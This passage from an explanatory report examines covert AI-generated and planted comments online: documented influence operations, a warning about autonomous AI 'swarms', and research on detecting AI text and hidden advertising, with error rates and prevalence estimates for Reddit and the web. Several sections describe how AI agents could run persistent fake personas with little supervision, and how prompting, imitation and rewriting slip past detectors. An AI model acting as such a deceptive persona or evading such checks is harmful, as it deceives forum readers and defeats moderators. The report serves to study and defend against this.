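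The police-linked effort also gives a rare view of a campaign whose posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. In October 2025 a user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for the posts and found YouTube videos with at most four views and an image with 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so some posts may have been removed before anyone could count them. This is modest evidence that hidden campaigns can fail as badly as exposed ones. But OpenAI knows about the operation only because somebody carelessly pasted its internal reports into ChatGPT, so it may not be representative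 of campaigns run by more careful operators.

Other campaigns come to light because someone boasts about them. Klink and CiviClick publicized their results in a trade magazine, as Trap Plan did with its Reddit posts. People boast about their successes and probably exaggerate them, so these cases are biased in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. The Zurich experiment is less prone to either bias because researchers ran it and recorded the outcomes. Its comments did well on the forum, which shows that AI comments don't always go unnoticed, but one well-made campaign on a forum devoted to debate doesn't show how common such campaigns are.

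The case for greater concern rests on a different kind of future campaign. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about groups of AI agents that together control many accounts. Each account would keep a stable identity and remember its past conversations. The group would track which messages work, adjust them and spread across platforms with little human supervision. Readers might then mistake agreement among invented people for a real consensus. If such a swarm wrote varied comments and joined communities gradually, it would also lack the repetition that exposed the old water armies.

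The article warns about what the technology makes possible but does not measure existing campaigns, and the public record gives some reasons for doubt. The operators behind Data Center Bandwagon had planned much of what the article describes. Their working documents discuss believable everyday personas, accounts that interact with each other, backup accounts, and repeated testing of topics and audiences. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions. Despite this planning, most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no response.

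That doesn't settle the matter, because that campaign still relied on people to run it, and agents can now carry out long tasks much more reliably than when most of these operations began. An agent that spends a year being useful on a small forum could earn the reputation that these accounts lacked. If this worked, it would also be the kind of operation least likely to appear in a threat report.

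### Where the comparison with advertising fails

Political operators often seem to be trying to satisfy whoever counts their output. In Trolling Stone, the instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day and asked for daily progress reports. The High Five operators had ChatGPT produce statistics for their sales pitches. A contractor paid for volume has little reason to care that nobody replies. A skincare seller can look at sales and drop a method that doesn't work, so commercial campaigns that last may be better than these political ones. But an agency that bills a brand by the number of mentions has the same incentive as the political contractor.

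Covert advertising can also reach more receptive readers than political comments do. Someone scrolling past a news story on Facebook didn't ask for a stranger's opinion of the vice president and probably has their own, whereas someone who asks a forum which spray to buy wants an answer and will read the replies. An advertiser can also succeed by persuading far fewer people. Changing an election takes many votes, but a few extra sales can pay for many planted comments.

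Posting a large number of comments can help a political campaign, but on a product forum such as r/SkincareAddiction, 20,000 messages about one spray would quickly get the brand banned. The net neutrality campaign could serve its purpose even if no official read more than a few of the 8.5 million comments, because the number itself looked like public support. The High Five operators likewise wanted to fill Facebook's comment sections, so likes and replies are an imperfect measure of what they achieved.

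Likes and replies are an even worse measure of a comment's effect when the intended reader is a chatbot. A product comment with no likes or replies can still turn up in a chatbot's answer, whereas a political comment that nobody answers has probably failed.

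## Can anyone tell a planted comment from a real one?

A moderator looking at a suspicious comment has to work out whether a machine wrote it, whether it is a hidden advertisement, and whether the account is one of several run by the same operator. Each task needs different evidence, and software that does one well may not help with the others.

| Task | Evidence | Genuine comment at risk | Planted comment likely to slip through |
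|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing machine-written text | Word choice and phrasing | A customer's own experience, polished by a chatbot | A paid shill's own writing |
| Recognizing hidden promotion | Purchase links, sales language, focus on one brand | An enthusiastic customer's praise | A casual mention without a link |
| Recognizing coordinated accounts | Timing, account histories, shared behavior | Fans who follow the same threads | A single comment from a single account |

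Researchers have studied how to detect machine-written text far more than the other two tasks, probably because it is the only one where they can be sure of the right answer. They generate the machine-written texts themselves, but they rarely know who was paid to comment.

### People and chatbots as judges

Most people can't recognize a short machine-written review. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, researchers in Nottingham studied how customers write on Amazon, then had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 fake reviews of home and kitchen products. The prompt asked for a relaxed tone, uneven lengths and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. In random order, 288 British adults read these and 25 real reviews and judged whether each one was real or fake.

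Participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They accepted 65.8 percent of the real reviews as real, but also 64.2 percent of the fakes. Their average confidence was 67 percent, but the more confident participants were no more accurate, and neither were those with more experience using chatbots.

Participants distrusted high ratings and strong praise, which helped them catch glowing fakes but also made them reject glowing reviews from real customers. A marketer can get around this suspicion by asking the model to include a small reservation, like those in the r/SkincareAddiction comments whose writers said they had expected the product to be too aggressive.

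The researchers gave the same reviews to seven leading chatbots of early 2025. The chatbots scored between 36 and 50 percent and caught only about 9 percent of the fakes. One, Grok-3, labeled every review real.

Chatbots have improved a great deal since then. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models a single text each time and asked who wrote it. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was right 94 percent of the time. In a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, which matched the performance of Pangram, a leading commercial detector. One author works for Pangram, though the finding that ordinary chatbots match its product does not favor the company.

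But these documents averaged 751 words, while the real reviews in the Nottingham experiment averaged 36. The newer result is good news for editors and teachers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone can spot a fake three-sentence comment on a face spray.

### How AI-text detectors work

Some AI-text detectors measure how predictable the words are, like the perplexity filter in the Cornell Tech experiment. A language model reads the passage and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The detector then averages the logarithms of these probabilities over all *n* tokens:

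*L* = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

Language models tend to pick words that other language models also rate as likely, whereas people make less predictable choices. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains that a high average likelihood across a text's words therefore suggests a machine wrote it. Binoculars, a more elaborate detector based on this idea, uses two models instead of one.

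Pangram instead uses a neural network trained on human texts and on generated texts that closely match them, so the network can't rely on differences in subject. To reduce false positives, its developers also repeatedly search for human texts that the network mistakes for generated ones and train it on those.

Every detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more machine-written comments but also wrongly flags more comments written by people.

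### Why short comments are hard

*L* is an average, so it is much less stable over 10 tokens than over 200. If the tokens varied independently, its random error would shrink with the square root of *n*, making it about 4.5 times as large for 10 tokens as for 200. This is only a rough guide, because words in a sentence depend on each other.

Developers usually choose a detector's threshold using long passages. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) set thresholds using 200-token passages and applied them to 10-token passages. Binoculars wrongly flagged 29 percent of the human passages, while the simple average flagged only about 1 percent. The simple average may flag so few because the opening words of any text are hard to predict, which makes them look human.

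Setting a separate threshold for each text length kept false positives at 5 percent at every length. This protects human writers, but the detector will miss more machine-written comments when they are short, because short texts contain less information. Janga and Zhan propose that the detector give no verdict when a passage is too short.

Trained commercial detectors seem to do better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested several on text from four models, including Amazon reviews of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of the short human reviews and missed at most 1.5 percent of the short reviews from any one model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.0 percent and missed between 1.5 and 13.4 percent, depending on the model. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short passages. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small,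 and the study used the thresholds that worked best on its own texts, which a forum moderator couldn't do.

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test to a real forum. The team had two open models imitate thousands of real Reddit and Telegram users, using each person's earlier messages. The generated messages averaged 136 characters. The team measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen AI message higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

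Existing open detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70. A detector that the team trained on such imitations scored 0.97, and 0.92 on messages under 50 characters. But it scored only 0.71 on messages from AI-run Twitter accounts that other researchers had found. The team didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, so it is unclear how much of this weakness they share.

### Imitation, rewriting and editing

The research organization Epoch AI tested how well the June 2026 versions of three detectors catch AI text that imitates a writer's style. It gave three recent models five 500-word passages by each of 99 established writers. For each writer, every model wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose, then a second piece on that subject from a simple prompt. The detectors caught nearly all the pieces from simple prompts, but Pangram missed 10 percent of the imitations, GPTZero 11 percent and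 Originality.ai 18 percent. A marketer could similarly have a model imitate a few popular comments from the target forum. However, most of the misses were in scientific writing, and Pangram missed only 4 percent of the imitated blog posts.

Rewriting can defeat detectors more thoroughly. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models reduce human-written abstracts to their key points and expand them again. Pangram missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Newer models weren't consistently harder to catch. Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors tended to fail when a new model's vocabulary differed sharply from that of its predecessors.

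Pangram has since retired the version they tested. The five results below come from different versions, so they can't be used to rank the texts by how hard they are to detect, but they show how much detection depends on the text.

| Test of Pangram | Texts | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Amazon reviews under 50 words | 1.9% | 0–1.5% |
| Epoch AI | 500 words, simple prompt | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
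| Epoch AI | 500 words, imitating a writer | 0 of 495 | 10% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Abstracts rewritten by AI | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8% |
| Desai and colleagues | Mixed documents, average 751 words | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |

Pangram advertises 99.98 percent accuracy on AI-generated text, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Independent tests found low rates of false positives, which broadly supports the company's claim, at least for longer texts. But the share of AI text it catches varies too much for one number to summarize.

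Text that a person drafted and a model edited causes a different problem, because people disagree about how to classify it. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2 percent of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only beyond a certain amount of editing.

AI editing also makes human writing more like fully generated writing. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) measured this with 936 human drafts, 188 of them from Reddit. The paper's own detector caught 79 percent of AI-written texts when its threshold was set to flag 5 percent of the drafts. After models had edited 60 to 80 percent of each draft, the detector caught only 52 percent of AI-written texts when set to flag 5 percent of the edited drafts.

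Desai and colleagues also asked the models to judge separately who had supplied the ideas. When a person had the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a human 99 percent of the time. This kind of judgment could help the woman in Lisbon, whose experience with the spray is her own, but it wouldn't expose a shill who gives a chatbot a list of selling points, because those are a person's ideas too.

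Checking comments also costs more than writing them. At Pangram's standard price in November 2026, checking 1,000 comments of 75 words would cost about $38, while the cheapest OpenAI model could write them for 25 cents. A forum could pay much less by using a chatbot to check comments, but chatbots' strong detection results come from long documents.

### Recognizing an advertisement

Software has to infer what an author wants in order to recognize hidden promotion. Zheng and colleagues built the CHASM dataset to test whether it can. The dataset contains 4,992 Rednote posts with their images and comments. Of these posts, 612 (12.3 percent) are covert advertisements. Another 1,127 are ordinary posts that mention products, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

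Five students labeled the posts, with three voting on each post about a product. They checked for exaggerated language, a focus on one brand, and a way to buy the product, such as a link in an image or an invitation to a private chat. Genuine posts more often compared brands or mentioned faults.

The researchers settled the answers to a set of test questions by discussion. Individual students matched those answers 78 percent of the time, and voting raised this to 94 percent. That is good agreement with the researchers' opinion, but nobody checked the labels against payment records, so an advertisement that fooled everyone counts as a genuine post.

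Three measures describe how well a model does:

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are advertisements.
- Recall is the share of all advertisements that the model flags.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model needs both to score well.

Zheng and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-4o had the best F1 without extra training, at 59.7 percent, with a precision of 46.4 percent and a recall of 83.6 percent. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on part of the dataset. Its F1 on the remaining posts rose from 42.1 to 75.6 percent, with a precision of 78.3 percent and a recall of 73.2 percent.

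Suppose GPT-4o checks 1,000 posts, 123 of which are advertisements. It catches about 103 of the advertisements. Only 46.4 percent of its flags are correct, so it must also flag about 119 of the 877 genuine posts, or 13.5 percent.

On a forum with fewer advertisements, the same model looks much worse. If the advertisements make up a share *b* of all posts, and the model flags a share *f* of the genuine ones, then

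precision = *b* × recall / (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

If *b* were 2 percent, 1,000 posts would include 20 advertisements. GPT-4o would catch about 17 of them but also flag about 133 genuine posts, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

| Per 1,000 posts | GPT-4o, 12.3% ads | GPT-4o, 2% ads | Trained Qwen, 12.3% ads | Trained Qwen, 2% ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements caught | 103 of 123 | 17 of 20 | 90 of 123 | 15 of 20 |
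| Genuine posts flagged | 119 | 133 | 25 | 28 |
| Flags that are correct | 46% | 11% | 78% | 34% |

The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same on the second forum, which they may not. Even so, the trained model is more useful to a moderator than GPT-4o, because it wastes far less of the moderator's time even though it misses more advertisements.

The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, given how quickly chatbots learned to recognize AI prose, but it is hard to guess by how much. Some of GPT-4o's mistakes were crude, such as flagging posts that had nothing to do with a product, and a stronger model should avoid those. It would probably still make mistakes when a seller's praise reads just like a customer's.

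Many of the clues were also outside the post. The researchers examined 34 of the trained model's errors, and in 12 of them the model had missed a clue in the comments, such as a shopping link. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest checking posts again as the discussion develops. In the PepPal thread on r/biohackers, for example, the poster added the link to the app only after people had replied. A planted Reddit comment may contain even fewer clues, with no pictures, links or replies.

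### What moderators notice

Moderators look for the same kinds of clues but know the forum better. Dan, the r/loseit moderator who watches for exact brand names, told The Verge that advertisers have "an agenda that a normal poster doesn't have", and that this usually gives them away. He also suspects AI when the last paragraph of a post begins with "I'm curious to know". Exact brand names and an agenda are signs of promotion by either a person or a chatbot, while the stock phrase is only a sign that a chatbot wrote the post.

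On r/indieheads, a suspicious commenter looked forward to preordering a record on "Coral Green vinyl". Matty Monroe, a moderator who also works in music marketing, thought the comment sounded like something a label's social media manager would post. On r/SkincareAddiction, moderators used to look for before-and-after pictures that matched those in the brand's product listings. Maya Adivi now also notices open-ended questions that resemble what people ask chatbots.

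A marketer who reads about these cues can avoid some of them, for example by telling the model to leave out "I'm curious to know", but the comment still has to name the product.

It is hard to know how accurate moderators are, because a sock puppet's owner has little reason to confess after a ban and an innocent member's protest sounds much like a guilty one's. The r/indieheads case is unusual because the moderators contacted one of the labels they suspected and reached a compromise with it.

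### Evidence from accounts

Account behavior can provide evidence beyond the wording of a single comment. Trokhymovych and colleagues explain that traditional bot detectors look for accounts that post very often or at regular intervals, or that have unusual connections to other accounts. An account's history can show a sudden change of subject, or months of silence followed by praise for one brand. Accounts that appear unrelated may also be linked if, for example, they repeatedly comment in the same threads within minutes of each other.

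Suppose a forum has 1,000 threads a month and two members each comment in ten of them. If they chose threads at random, they would have 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1 threads in common on average. If two accounts share six threads and recommend the same skin spray in all of them, the overlap is probably not chance. It could still be innocent, since people with the same skin problem might choose the same threads. Moderators can see only public activity, but the platform can also compare votes, devices and login addresses.

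Text evidence is also stronger when it comes from many of an account's messages. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged a detector's scores over all of an account's messages, its AUC on the Twitter accounts rose from 0.72 to 0.99. With only 20 messages per account, it was about 0.97. This suggests that moderators should judge accounts instead of single comments wherever they can.

But the method probably works less well than this result suggests. The AI-run accounts in that test had revealed they were AI in their own messages, and they predate the current generation of models. Averaging also works only if a model wrote most of what the account posted. If a marketer buys an account with three years of human comments and adds two planted ones, the average will look human.

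Models can now sometimes recognize individual writers too. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, given one recent Reddit comment and no web access, named the right username 31 percent of the time, and 69 percent of the time for people with more than 500 posts in the past year. This could help unmask sock puppets only if the model has seen a lot of the person's writing. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, named none of the accounts that had no previous activity in the subreddit. The technique therefore threatens the anonymity of loyal members much more than that of a shill with a new account.

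### False accusations

A mistaken verdict can harm the person accused. The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem* reports that nearly every recent high-profile accusation of AI writing began with the AI detector Pangram. In March 2026 a major publisher withdrew a horror novel days before its American release, partly because of a Pangram result. Some of the accusations may be true, but Desai and colleagues report that an author accused of using AI for a story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was cleared of misconduct and won the overall prize.

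Detectors misjudge some writers more often than others. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of academic writing by non-native English speakers, two simple detectors based on predictability wrongly flagged more than 99 percent of the texts as AI-generated. The better commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes, but a volunteer moderator may well use a free tool instead.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old open detector of AI-generated text on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of the posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of the others. The difference is small, and some of the flagged posts may have come from a chatbot.

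Small tests can't rule out error rates that matter on a large forum. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts. With so small a sample, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 150 wrongly flagged comments in every 10,000 written by people. Jabarian and Imas recommend first deciding what rate of false accusations is acceptable, such as one in 200 human texts, and then setting the detector's threshold to match.

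Even a very accurate detector of AI text can lead to false accusations of advertising. A forum might have 10,000 comments, including 200 that marketers planted using AI and 500 that honest members polished with a chatbot. If the detector flags 95 percent of the planted comments, half of the polished ones and 0.5 percent of the rest, it will flag about 190 planted comments, 250 polished ones and 46 that people wrote unaided. Only those 46 are clear mistakes, but moderators who treat every flagged comment as advertising will be wrong about roughly 60 percent of them.

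GPTZero and Pangram can also label a text "mixed", and counting that label as AI use can increase false positives. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers did this. GPTZero's rate rose only slightly, but it rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident verdicts.

People can also become suspicious faster than they get better at spotting fakes. On r/RealOrAI, a subreddit where people guess whether pictures and videos are genuine, the community's collective verdicts were right 72 percent of the time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) reports that members leaned toward calling real things fake, and that this bias grew over the year. Something similar may be happening in product forums. Adivi told The Verge that even a long, detailed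 explanation of a study can now look suspicious on r/SkincareAddiction, and that she has become warier of small brands, though she would like more of them to succeed.

Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detector to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any punishment. A genuine member who is banned by mistake may lose years of posts and a reputation that no other account can replace, while a banned marketer can verify a new account for about 25 cents.

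## How much online discussion is AI-generated or planted?

A detector that is too unreliable to judge a single comment can still help estimate how many of a million comments a language model wrote, because researchers can measure its average error and correct for it. The best current estimate for Reddit is that language models wrote about 2 percent of replies of at least 50 words. Nobody has a comparable estimate for planted comments, and the AI figure can't be used as one because people write planted comments too.

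### What a browser extension counted

The largest recent count comes from Pangram, the company behind the detector. In April 2026 it released an extension for the Chrome browser that checks social media posts as the user scrolls past them. Some users agreed to share their results, and in July Pangram published figures for 1,002,627 posts on five platforms, as PPC Land reports. The company left out anything under 50 words and counted each post only once. Overall, 13.8 percent of the posts came back as AI-generated. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* breaks down the fully AI-generated share by platform and length:

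| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Replies made up 72 percent of the Reddit items, or roughly 265,000, and the detector classified 98.1 percent of them as human-written. But it classified 11.6 percent of top-level posts, the ones that open a thread, as AI-written. Even compared with replies of similar length, top-level posts were 5.25 times as likely to be classified as AI-generated. Pangram suggests that Reddit's spam rules catch accounts that generate replies in bulk but let the occasional generated post through.

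A count of AI-generated posts can understate how much discussion covert advertising prompts. If an operator plants a generated question, like the one about vitamin D, and forty members reply sincerely, the survey counts one AI post and forty human replies.

LinkedIn accounted for about a third of the posts and 62 percent of those flagged as AI-generated. People post there under their own names, and readers know they are often promoting themselves or their employers. The platform with the most AI text therefore doesn't necessarily have the most hidden advertising.

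With this many posts, random sampling error is tiny. The larger uncertainty is whose screens the posts appeared on. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* presents the data as a measure of what people see, and it comes closer to that than a count of websites nobody visits. But Pangram counted each post once, so a post that a thousand users saw counts the same as one that a single user saw. The data also leaves out comments that Reddit or a moderator had already removed.

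Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install a detector are more likely to mute accounts that post AI text. That makes sense for LinkedIn and X, where readers choose whom to follow. His reasoning applies less to Reddit, where anyone who opens a thread sees everyone's replies. A moderator who installed the detector to check suspicious posts would push the figure up.

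Pangram also benefits when people worry about AI text. It sells detection software and has a partnership with Substack, one of the platforms in the survey, and the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures raised $9 million for it in July, according to Columbia Journalism Review. This interest shows mostly in which findings the company emphasizes. An extract from its report, beSpacific's *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, opens the key findings by stating that one in four long posts were fully AI-generated, nearly twice the rate for all posts. The figure for Reddit replies is harder to dismiss, because a company that sells detectors has little to gain from reporting that 98.1 percent of them are human.

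The survey allows a rough upper limit on one kind of planted comment. Suppose that every reply not judged human was a plant, and that all of them were in the roughly 40 percent of Reddit discussions that the company calls commercial. If those discussions get a typical number of replies, plants would make up just under 5 percent of the longer replies in them. This is an average, and the share could be far higher in a few product forums. The estimate also leaves out plants that people wrote and those that the detector missed.

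### Earlier counts on Reddit

Two academic studies with data ending in 2024 also found little AI text on Reddit. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector and ran it on about 1.2 million Medium posts, 245,000 Quora answers and 982,000 Reddit comments. On Medium, the detector flagged 1.8 percent of posts from January 2022 as AI-generated and 37 percent of those from October 2024. On Quora, the flagged share peaked at 39 percent in August 2023 and fell to about 20 percent by the fall of 2024. On Reddit, it rose only from 1.3 percent to 2.5 percent by July 2024.

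Much of that 2.5 percent must be error, because the same detector flagged 1.7 percent of Reddit comments known to be human. If *s* is the share of AI texts that a detector catches and *f* is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The detector flagged 2.45 percent of comments in July 2024. If it caught 98 percent of AI comments and wrongly flagged 1.70 percent of human ones, the true AI share was (2.45 − 1.70) / (98 − 1.70), or about 0.8 percent. If it wrongly flagged only 1.3 percent, the share it flagged in early 2022, the true share was 1.2 percent. Detectors often do worse on real forums than in their developers' tests, but even if this one caught only half of the AI comments, the true share would be about 2 percent.

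La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They flagged a comment only if their detector gave it at least a 99 percent chance of being machine-written. AI text was marginal overall but varied widely by forum and month. It peaked at 6.3 percent in r/askscience and 7.7 percent in r/malefashionadvice, both in July 2023, and never rose above 1.3 percent in r/politics. About 2 percent of active users posted all the flagged comments. La Cava and colleagues make no claim about the exact share, because lowering the threshold from 99 to 95 percent doubled their estimate.

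La Cava and colleagues' highest figure, 8.5 percent in r/teenagers in February 2023, is doubtful because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. They attribute those earlier comments to older text generators, but the comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and a detector that looks for predictable text would also flag repetitive comments written by people. The peak in r/malefashionadvice is more relevant to covert advertising because people go to that forum for advice on what to wear, but the study didn't check whether the flagged comments named any brands.

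Voting didn't weed out the AI comments. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI comments and other comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month, and found a consistent difference in only 26. The AI comments scored higher in 25 of those. The comparison didn't account for the topic or the author's popularity.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), a newer study, measured the change in AI comments instead of their share. It used 223,775 comments to compare communities where people look for information with other communities. AI comments did not increase faster in the information-seeking communities, and one detector indicated a relative fall of 5.7 percent. However, the comparison would have missed an equal increase in both groups, and that detector could reliably recognize only comments written by GPT-4o.

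### The comments too short to count

The three counts of AI text on Reddit leave out short comments because detectors make more mistakes when they have less text. Pangram's cutoff is 50 words. Sun and colleagues used 150 characters, or roughly 25 words, and La Cava and colleagues used 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words. The detector built by Sun's team was right about 94 percent of the time on texts below its cutoff and more than 98 percent on longer ones. If 1 or 2 percent of comments are AI-generated, six errors in every hundred would outnumber the AI-generated comments.

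The length cutoff in *Machines in the Crowd?* removed 29 million of 38 million comments, so the data can't show how much of the total AI wrote. If AI wrote 2 percent of the long comments that remained and none of the short ones, its share of all comments would be about 0.5 percent. If it also wrote 10 percent of the short ones, its share would be about 8 percent.

Ordinary short comments are probably less likely to be AI-written than long ones. Pangram found that pattern on four of its five platforms, and 404 Media points out that people rarely bother to generate a reply of a few words. But a marketer's software produces short comments as easily as long ones, and a passing mention of a face spray may look less suspicious than three paragraphs about it. Any of these length cutoffs would have excluded nearly all of the very short comments in the High Five campaign. The published shares may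 therefore overstate how much AI text is in ordinary discussion and miss many of the comments advertisers plant.

### Why the figures for web pages are higher

Studies of the web as a whole report much more AI text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. The samples spanned 33 months and included only English-language sites, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. By mid-2025, AI had written at least part of about 35 percent of the new sites.

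*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, examined 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages, old and new combined, showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35 percent. However, Pew notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages in a snapshot carry a date and that these are not a random selection.

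The newest estimate is more than twice Pew's 10 percent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages in many languages. It estimates that in August 2026, 24 percent of all pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. A difference in the languages covered can't explain the gap from Pew's figure, because it found more AI text on English pages than on others.

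Part of the difference comes from correcting for detector error, which Pew didn't do, but the formula above suggests that this doesn't explain all of it. If Pew's detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human pages, as it seems to have done with pages from before ChatGPT, it would have had to miss more than 60 percent of AI pages for the true share to be 24 percent. That miss rate seems too high, although lightly edited text is hard to detect. The choice of pages probably matters too, since Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

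All three web studies used versions of Pangram's detector, though Visokay and colleagues also used a second one for English pages. Pew's study and Dolezal's both found 35 percent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because a flaw in the detector would affect both. Pew also found that em dashes, which chatbots use heavily, appear about twice as often on recent pages as in 2023. That finding doesn't depend on a detector, but people may also have picked up the habit from reading AI text.

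These are percentages of web pages, not comments. A page can be a company's product description, a recipe or an entire forum thread, and a thread counts as one page however many people wrote in it. AI text is also more common on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected group of sites, compared with 11.6 percent in the most connected group, which includes Yahoo and the Internet Archive. If a dog-walking service has a chatbot write its home page, that page adds to the total but doesn't deceive anyone about who is selling.

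### How much is planted

Researchers can't count covert promotion without finding out who stood to gain from each comment, and the text rarely reveals that. Covert advertisements make up 12.3 percent of the CHASM dataset, but this is not an estimate for Rednote as a whole, because Zheng and colleagues built the dataset as a hard test for software.

*The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes a similar obstacle in research on influencers who are secretly paid to promote politicians. Researchers first have to identify the sponsored posts, and then need large amounts of account and engagement data to work out how common they are. Reddit could do this for product recommendations by checking the logins, devices and votes behind a random sample, but no such audit seems to be public.

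Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set two detectors to flag 1 percent of older articles and found that they flagged more than 5 percent of new English ones. The flagged articles were often self-promotional or took one side of a controversy, which suggests that people with something to sell were among the early users of AI on Wikipedia. The study doesn't show what share of Wikipedia's promotional articles are AI-written, because the detectors did not flag those that people wrote themselves.

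Vijeh, the knife enthusiast, made the most direct attempt to find paid recommendations on Reddit. He also runs a website for knife collectors, and he used software that picks out brand names to search 51,129 comments from six knife subreddits. He was looking for a few accounts that kept naming the same brand to people who asked what to buy, which is the pattern a batch of planted comments would probably leave. One seller of such comments, REDCmts, charged $9.99 for a single Reddit comment and $699.99 for a hundred in September 2026.

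Vijeh scored the 987 members who had written at least ten comments on how often they named a brand, with extra weight for naming the same one each time. The top 5 percent, or 49 accounts, wrote 11.3 percent of the 1,471 brand mentions in threads where somebody wanted buying advice. He then shuffled the names on all the brand mentions 1,000 times, which kept each account's number of mentions the same but spread them randomly across threads. By chance, the 49 accounts would have written 7.9 percent of the mentions in the advice threads.

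The difference comes to about 50 mentions, or 3.4 percent of the total. It was much larger for one brand, where the top accounts wrote 31 percent of the mentions in buying threads instead of the expected 8 percent. A brand picked from many is more likely to look unusual by chance, but a fourfold difference is still striking.

Vijeh notes that this shows concentration, not who paid for it. A devoted fan or an employee of the knife maker who posts in the evenings would leave the same pattern. People who enjoy answering buying questions also name brands often, because that is what askers want. He then looked at the top accounts' full Reddit histories, which went back 4.5 years and covered 66 subreddits, the same as in a comparison group. This makes cheap new accounts less likely but doesn't rule out bought ones, since REDCmts advertises "real, aged accounts".

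The 3.4 percent isn't an upper limit on paid mentions either. An account that planted three comments and disappeared would not be among the 987 members, and a campaign that spread its mentions across many accounts might not show up in the top 5 percent. The result also depended on having enough data. In an earlier version with 21,673 comments, the top accounts wrote 7.6 percent of the mentions, too close to the 7.1 percent expected by chance to tell the two apart.

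The best-measured share of fake comments is still the net neutrality consultation's, at about 80 percent. Nobody has investigated product recommendations on a forum in the same way, so only the last row of the table is about promotion, and it doesn't give a share of planted comments.

| Source | Platform | Period | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, in PPC Land | Reddit | April–June 2026 | Replies of at least 50 words seen by extension users | 98.1% human-written |
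| Pangram, in PPC Land | Reddit | April–June 2026 | Top-level posts of at least 50 words seen by extension users | 11.6% AI-written |
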